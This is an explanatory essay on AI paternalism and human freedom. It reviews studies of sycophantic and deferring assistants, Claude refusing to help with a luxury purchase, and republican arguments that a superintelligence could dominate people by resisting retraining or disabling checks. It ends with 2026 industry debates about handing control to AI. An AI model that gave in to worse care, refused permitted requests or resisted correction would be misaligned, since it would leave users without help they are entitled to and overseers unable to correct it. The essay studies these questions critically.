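Users of AI systems often want the machine to decide for them. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used an automated tool to examine 1.5 million conversations with Claude without reading them individually. They looked for conversations that could lead users to form false beliefs about reality, make value judgements that weren't really their own, or act in ways that didn't fit their values.

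Severe potential to distort beliefs, the most common kind of severe case, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. The rates were higher in conversations about relationships and lifestyle. In one pattern, users repeatedly asked Claude what to say to a romantic partner, over 50 to 100 or more exchanges. Claude wrote complete messages and sometimes specified how many hours to wait before sending them. Some users who sent such messages later regretted it and felt that the words weren't theirs.

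These users asked for the messages, so this isn't paternalism, and Sharma and colleagues say that deferring to someone is not harmful in itself. They mostly measured the potential for harm, because a transcript seldom shows what a person did afterwards. Their method also requires judging whether someone's choice reflects their real values. A paternalist has to make the same judgement, and the experiments in Cologne give some reason to doubt that outsiders make it well.

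Users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm. A company that trained its models on such ratings could therefore end up encouraging people to hand over more control. These conversations also made up a larger share of rated conversations in late 2025 than in late 2024. The researchers don't know why, but different people may have been leaving ratings.

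Reliance may also grow with use. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people talk to a language model about relationships every day for five days. Only some of the models had personal details about their user. Repeated use had more effect than these details on how competent, useful and close the model seemed. Getting advice from a model also affected how willing people said they were to ask other people for advice.

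### Advice that gives way

An assistant can make the opposite mistake and tell people what they want to hear, which AI researchers call sycophancy. A patient whose adviser does this still makes the decision, but without the benefit of the adviser's better judgement.

*When Pleasing the User Compromises Care* (Mishra, Beniwal and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models give worse care advice when the user prefers it, using 450 cases based on clinical guidelines. A simulated parent, pet owner or adult child asked a model what care to give, and in some conversations also said they preferred a worse option. For each model, the researchers kept the cases it had first answered well and continued them for up to five turns. Stating a preference for the worse option increased the share of cases that ended in inappropriate care by 10.0 to 51.1 percentage points, depending on the model. Claude Sonnet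 5 gave inappropriate advice in 7.1% of these cases at the first reply, 42.0% by the second and 70.2% by the fifth.

The medical facts stayed the same throughout, so the models weren't learning anything about the patient's condition. In 112 cases about older people, the researchers also compared a patient who stated the worse preference with an adult child who stated it for the patient, and found no clear overall difference in how far the models gave way. This matters because a patient has some claim to refuse good care, and their child has much less to refuse it for them. The main results come from simulated users and an AI judge, but two medical trainees who reviewed 60 of the conversations also found more failures when the user stated a worse preference.

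Sycophantic advice doesn't always lead to worse decisions, however. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,500 people ten tasks each from a set of 30, such as investing money or forecasting share prices. People first said which way they were leaning, and some then talked to a chatbot before deciding. The chatbot offered 63% more arguments for their leaning than against it. Even so, among people who had leaned in opposite directions, those who used the chatbot ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than those who didn't. On tasks with a correct answer, chatbot users' accuracy improved by 0.12 standard deviations.

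Apparently the chatbot flattered people and still told them things they hadn't considered. When Conlon and Schwardmann made it more sycophantic, its effect on people's choices shrank until the researchers could no longer distinguish it from zero. People also found this version less useful and less enjoyable. That seems to conflict with the approving ratings from Claude's users. But many of those users were asking about their own relationships, and may have wanted agreement more than they would when forecasting share prices.

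Both results are compatible with the rule that a capable adviser should defer to a person's decision without changing its advice to match. An adviser who says "I still think you should have the operation, but it's up to you" leaves the patient free to choose. If the adviser instead starts saying that the operation isn't needed, the patient loses information they would have used. The models in the medical study were asked only for advice, so respect for the user's choice gave them no reason to change that advice.

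### Help that an assistant withholds

An assistant can also protect people from themselves by refusing to help, which may be the most common form of paternalism in today's systems. In *Adaptive Capitulation*, Lee (2026) gave three models conversations in which an upset user says that people look down on them. The user then asks for a luxury item, a famous partner, or a way to lose weight that might include drugs and surgery, hoping it will fix the problem.

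All three models usually told the user that their plan wouldn't solve the real problem. GPT 5.4 still supported the plan in 91% of sessions and Grok 4.1 in 99%, while Claude 4.6 never did. When the user asked about a luxury item, Claude gave no shopping suggestions and instead asked an average of about four questions per reply, such as why the user spent time with people who made them feel ridiculous.

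The 900 sessions repeated the same three conversations, so the percentages show how consistent each model was, not how it treats upset people in general. The scoring also counts any help with the plan as a failure. Lee recognises that withholding help has a drawback too, since a struggling adult is still entitled to information about handbags. Lee suggests answering the request and including one brief remark that leaves open another way of seeing the problem.

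By Mill's standard, Claude's refusal to discuss handbags is hard to defend. The user knew what a handbag was and how buying one would affect their bank balance, and there was plenty of time to warn them. The request about appetite suppressants is closer to Mill's bridge example, because the user may not know the risks. Even then, Mill would have wanted the assistant to explain them first.

In *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues tried to measure how well AI assistants support users' agency. They used language models to write users' requests and to score assistants' replies on six kinds of behaviour, including asking clarifying questions, encouraging learning, avoiding manipulation of the user's values, and leaving important decisions to the user. Support was low to moderate overall, and more capable models did not consistently do better. Anthropic's models did best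 on average but worst at avoiding manipulation of the user's values.

Such a benchmark can itself reward paternalism. Suppose a patient who trusts the assistant thinks it over and says "please just decide for me". An assistant that insists on handing the decision back would score well on leaving important decisions to the user, but it would be overriding the one choice the patient had made.

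## Whether power over others is objectionable even when it is never misused

An adviser who could operate on an unwilling patient but never does doesn't interfere with anyone, so objections to particular acts of paternalism don't apply. But the patient's refusal is effective only because the adviser chooses to respect it. Some political philosophers think this is enough to make the patient unfree.

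### The slave with a kind master

These philosophers call themselves republicans, after a tradition that goes back to ancient Rome. Their standard example is a slave whose master is kind and never interferes. Republicans say the slave is still unfree, because the master could start interfering at any time and the slave could not stop him. They therefore reject the view that being free only means that nobody gets in your way.

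Philip Pettit gave the best-known modern version of this view in *Republicanism* (1997). On his definition, one party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere arbitrarily in choices the other is in a position to make. Interference is arbitrary if it depends only on the interfering party's will and nothing forces that party to follow the other's interests as the other sees them. The kind master therefore dominates even if he never interferes, because he could do so at will. A tax inspector interferes with people every day but doesn't dominate them if the law limits her demands and citizens can contest them.

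Part of the worry about a kind master is ordinary risk. A master with a 1% chance of turning cruel each year has about a 26% chance of doing so within 30 years, and anyone would fear that. But the republican objection remains even if the chance is zero.

On this account, power to act is the part of a capability gap that matters, so an adviser who can only send letters doesn't dominate a patient unless the letters are too persuasive to resist.

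### Sparrow's argument against friendly machines

Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, applies Pettit's account to superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people in almost every kind of thinking. He begins with a remark by Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, that if people are lucky such machines might keep them as pets. Many researchers hope to make the machines friendly. Sparrow replies that the pets of kind owners are still pets. His argument runs as follows:

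1. People are free only if nobody has the capacity to interfere arbitrarily in their choices.
2. A superintelligence could interfere in people's choices and defeat any attempt to stop it.
3. Only its own wishes would therefore keep it from interfering.
4. Power that nothing but the holder's wishes restrains is arbitrary, even if those wishes are kind.
5. So a friendly superintelligence would dominate people and make them unfree.

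Sparrow borrows the second step of his argument from the researchers he is criticising, who worry about a machine's motives because they doubt that anyone could restrain it. He concludes that anyone who expects superintelligence should reconsider whether to research AI at all. He allows that people might have reason to accept life as pets in some circumstances, but thinks the benefits would have to be spectacular.

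Sparrow also considers the reply that a friendly AI would interfere only when this was good for people. He answers that it would then be a benevolent dictator, and people would still have no way to resist it. A defender might instead suggest that the AI ask people what they want and carry that out. Sparrow thinks this is closer to freedom but not enough, because free people need a government that listens to them and that they can overthrow.

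Another of his arguments uses Pettit's "eyeball test". Free citizens can look each other in the eye without fear or flattery, while people living under a superintelligence would have a strong incentive to pander to it, as dogs do to their owners. This is less convincing if people know the machine shares their goals, because they would then gain nothing by flattering it. People who were unsure of its goals might well pander to it.

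### Able to interfere, but unable to want to

Sparrow's argument depends on the premise that the machine could interfere without regard to people's interests. "Could" may mean that the machine would succeed if it tried, or that it might actually try. An agent that shares people's goals might have this ability but be incapable of choosing to misuse it.

Sparrow's answer is not entirely consistent. He writes that people are subject to the whims of a machine that could "eat" them if it ever wanted to, even if it never will want to, which suggests that ability is enough for domination. But he also writes that people would remain free if the machine's design made it impossible for it ever to want to act against their interests. He doubts that anyone could impose such a limit on a superintelligence, or that a machine with one would be a genuine agent. He adds that permanently locking in its motives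 would also lock in any mistake in its idea of what people's interests are.

Whether shared goals prevent a medical adviser from having arbitrary power over a patient depends on how the adviser comes to share them. An adviser with the fixed goal of recovery has arbitrary power, because nothing would make it follow the patient's wishes if the patient came to prefer a quiet death at home.

An adviser that wants whatever the patient wants is less objectionable, since its aims change when the patient's do. By Pettit's 1997 definition, it might not dominate the patient at all. In his later work, Pettit asks whether the person subject to interference controls it, and by that test the patient controls the adviser's ends but not its means. If the patient refuses an operation and the adviser thinks the patient has misjudged the risk, the refusal won't stop the adviser. So even when the two share goals,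 the patient doesn't control the adviser's power in the matters on which they can still disagree.

If the adviser could neither override a refusal nor come to want to, it would be hard to say what the patient was subject to, since the adviser could use its strength only as the patient allowed. An adviser who merely *chooses* to respect refusals is still like a kind master, who could choose otherwise.

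### Luck's comparison with God

*Freedom, AI and God* (Luck, 2024) argues that Sparrow's reasoning proves too much. Luck restates it as three premises: people should want to be free; if so, they shouldn't want anything to dominate them; and if so, they shouldn't want a friendly superintelligence to exist. If "God" replaces "a friendly superintelligence", the premises imply that people shouldn't want God to exist.

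Luck defines God minimally as an all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly good agent who may never intervene in the world. Sparrow's reasons apply to God at least as well as to a machine. God's goodness protects people no more than a dictator's benevolence does, and nobody could overthrow God or meet God as an equal. Anyone who would like God to exist, believer or not, must therefore reject one of the premises.

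This argument has no force against people who don't wish for a God, and a consistent republican could accept its conclusion. God and a superintelligent machine also differ in ways that matter in practice. God is good by definition, while engineers would have to make a machine good and everyone else would have to trust that they had succeeded. A few companies could choose to put everyone under a superintelligence, whereas nobody chooses whether God exists. But neither difference helps Sparrow defend his claim that even a machine that really is friendly would dominate people.

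Luck has a better reply to the doubt about agency. Most people are incapable of wanting to torture a child for fun, but they are still agents, so a machine incapable of hostile desires might be an agent too. This answers Sparrow's conceptual objection but not the practical one, because nobody has shown how to build such a limit into a superintelligence.

Luck then rejects the first premise, that people should want to be free, or at least completely free. In Luck's example, a friendly superintelligence helps people live in endless luxury, and they grow corrupt and decide to destroy every alien civilisation that might threaten them. They succeed unless the machine can act against their interests, in which case it stops them. Luck thinks the future in which it stops them is plainly better, even though the machine dominates humanity. Luck concludes that people should want "optimal" freedom, meaning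 as much freedom as they can have under something that is able to dominate them but would interfere only when that was right.

The example shows that power to stop people from harming others can be worth having, which even Mill would accept. It doesn't show that anyone should hold the same power over a patient's choice of treatment, where only the patient could suffer. It also isn't an example of shared goals, since a machine that fully shared those people's goals would have helped them attack. Luck's machine is safer for the aliens because it has moral aims of its own, and people would have to trust those aims as well as its loyalty.

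Luck also cites the philosopher Anca Gheaus on parents to show that some domination is acceptable. Removing parents' power to interfere arbitrarily with their children would sacrifice more important things, including good care and intimacy, so Gheaus argues for the least dominating arrangement that preserves them. Luck doesn't claim that adults are like children. But parental power is also easier to accept because children outgrow it and courts can take it away from parents who abuse it. A superintelligence might keep its lead permanently, and courts might be unable to enforce rulings against it.

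Luck isn't confident that a friendly superintelligence would be the right kind of agent to hold such power, and Sparrow admits that people might sometimes have reason to accept a master. They mostly differ over how much freedom is worth, and whether domination by a good enough agent is a loss that people should accept.

### Leaving, contesting and dividing power

Citizens live under governments far stronger than any of them, but republicans don't think this has to make them unfree. Pettit's remedy is to give citizens the power to contest government decisions. Arnold and Harris, quoted by Luck, propose a similar test, in which power is arbitrary to the extent that no effective rules or procedures reliably give the weaker party control over its use.

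The ability to leave may also matter. In *A General Theory of Domination and Justice* (2010), the political theorist Frank Lovett counts people as dominated only if they depend on a social relationship in which someone else holds arbitrary power over them. This would explain why a distant, kindly alien civilisation, another of Luck's examples, doesn't seem to make anyone on Earth less free. People who relied on a superintelligence for their medicine, income and defence, however, would meet the dependence condition.

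A wide capability gap makes it harder for the less capable agent to leave, even if no one prevents it. Suppose an adviser picks the right treatment 95% of the time and the best human doctor does so 70% of the time. The patient is free to leave the adviser, but would then have a much lower chance of recovery. If every hospital uses the same adviser, the patient can't avoid it by changing hospitals.

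A far more capable agent may be able to defeat the checks placed on it. A rule that it must obey the courts, or a switch that it could disable, works only while it chooses to comply. *Introducing Intelligence Age* (Ball, 2026) opens with James Madison's question whether "parchment barriers" are enough to restrain power. Human governments are also restrained by their need for soldiers and officials to carry out orders, because these people can report a crime or refuse to fire on a crowd. If machines do those jobs, that check disappears.

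A check on power may still begin with the stronger party's consent. A master can free a slave voluntarily, and the former slave is then free because the courts will stop the master from reversing the decision. An adviser who shared the patient's wish not to live under anyone's power would likewise have a reason to give up its own. It could agree to restrictions on itself, but these would free the patient from its power only if it could not later remove them, which depends on whether anyone else is strong enough to enforce them.

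Other AI systems might be able to check a highly capable AI adviser. Suppose a majority of five AI advisers must approve any decision to override a patient, and each has a 1% chance of turning against the patient. If their faults are independent, the chance that at least three turn is about 1 in 100,000. If they share the same training and the same faults, it could be close to 1%. But even five independent advisers could act together, and the patient would have no say in it. Dividing power among AI systems can therefore make misuse very unlikely, but in republican political theory it removes domination only if people also hold some of the power.

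People have the most control before they build an agent far more capable than they are. They can decide how many systems to connect it to, and can train it to accept correction while they are still able to retrain it. Once it can resist retraining, it obeys only because of its own dispositions. On Sparrow's view, people would then have lost their freedom, even though the agent's behaviour had not changed.

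### The public dispute of November 2026

Executives of the leading AI companies argued over a version of this question in November 2026. In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Mills (2026) reported for Axios, citing people familiar with Anthropic's internal discussions, that some of the company's employees agree that humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems once this is safe. She also cited Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who said in February that people would want to turn decisions over to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases". He had also said that people should stay in charge in many cases, even if they decided worse.

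Mills uses self-driving cars to illustrate the reasoning for handing control to AI. Once statistics show that the cars are safer than human drivers, people should drive much less, if at all. Similarly, if AI can cure diseases or prevent disasters better than anyone, refusing to hand over control looks irrational or even unethical. The argument is stronger because bad drivers also kill other people, who never agreed to bear that risk for the sake of the driver's independence.

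Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he wanted people to have agency over the future. Neither named Anthropic. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, Newsweek, 2026) reports that Altman also called a gradual handover a "terrible idea" and had warned the UN Security Council in September about systems making decisions that people no longer understood or controlled.

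Amodei answered on the day the Axios report appeared. He called it absurd to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will, and said AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, quotes him as saying that society should never sacrifice "legitimacy or self-determination at the altar of efficiency or security". He opposed letting AI govern. He had mixed views on letting it complete particular tasks, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug, but thought this would often be desirable and save many lives. He also accused rivals of repeating slogans about human control without doing anything different in their products. Constantin (2026), in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*, reports that Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, sided with him against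 the slogans.

Axios stood by its story, and The Straits Times noted in *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) that Amodei's post did not address his earlier remarks. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, finds the post consistent with Amodei's other public statements. But Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, thinks Amodei's writing and more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders make it reasonable to infer that he supports a handover.

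Amodei's distinction between governing and completing a task fits the republican account fairly well. A passenger can stop using a self-driving car, and a regulator can take it off the road, but there may be no way to dismiss a machine that runs the government. Delegating many separate tasks can create the same problem, however. Castro quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari's fear that people will stop understanding finance, politics and science. They would then keep the legal right to take decisions back but lose the ability to do so, like a patient who is entitled to ask for a human surgeon when there are none left.

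### What Microsoft's draft code would change

In September 2026, Microsoft AI released a draft *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, which it intends to guide its own models from 2027, according to Revell (2026), in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*. THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026) reports that the code ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. Under the code, models must accept shutdown and must fail at a task rather than work around the rules.

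Like Anthropic's constitution, the code accepts some losses when the model is right. The best argument for it is that people can recover from many failed tasks but might not recover from losing control. From a republican point of view, its weakness is that it shapes what a model is disposed to do, so a model strong enough to break the code would be obeying it by choice.

Microsoft's wider plan goes further, because it would limit the power itself. Microsoft AI's *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* describes systems that tend to specialise in particular domains and work within limits, rather than an unbounded entity with high autonomy. An adviser that can only recommend drugs is less able to rule anyone. The drawback is losing whatever a less restricted system could have achieved. Albergotti (2025) reports in *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge* that the company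 accepts giving up maximum capability.

### Disagreements of fact and of value

Some of this dispute is about facts. Accident records can show whether AI drives better than people, but it is much harder to find out whether people could keep control of a superintelligence. Mowshowitz thinks every alternative to a handover is either worse or too unstable to last, except not building superintelligence. If so, executives who promise both superintelligence and human control can't deliver both. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, said in a lecture that many people in the industry expect machines to take charge because they think it is inevitable, not because they think it is good (The Harvard Crimson, *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans*, 2026). Evidence that people could keep control would give those who hold this view a reason to change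 their minds.

Other disagreements would remain whatever the evidence showed. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, has said that if people built a godlike AI and satisfied themselves that it was fully aligned, he would rather let it choose humanity's direction. Teslo (2026) quotes this in *Handing over humanity* and doubts that anyone could establish that an AI was fully aligned. But she also asks two questions that proof of alignment would not answer: what democracy would mean in that world, and where most people's consent would come in.

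Suppose an AI government would save a million lives a year, everyone knew for certain that it shared their goals, and nobody could ever remove it. Alexander's position favours accepting this government, while Amodei's stated principle, taken literally, requires refusing it. Protection against bad rulers would not be a reason to refuse, so anyone who still refused would have to value self-government for its own sake and say how many lives it is worth.
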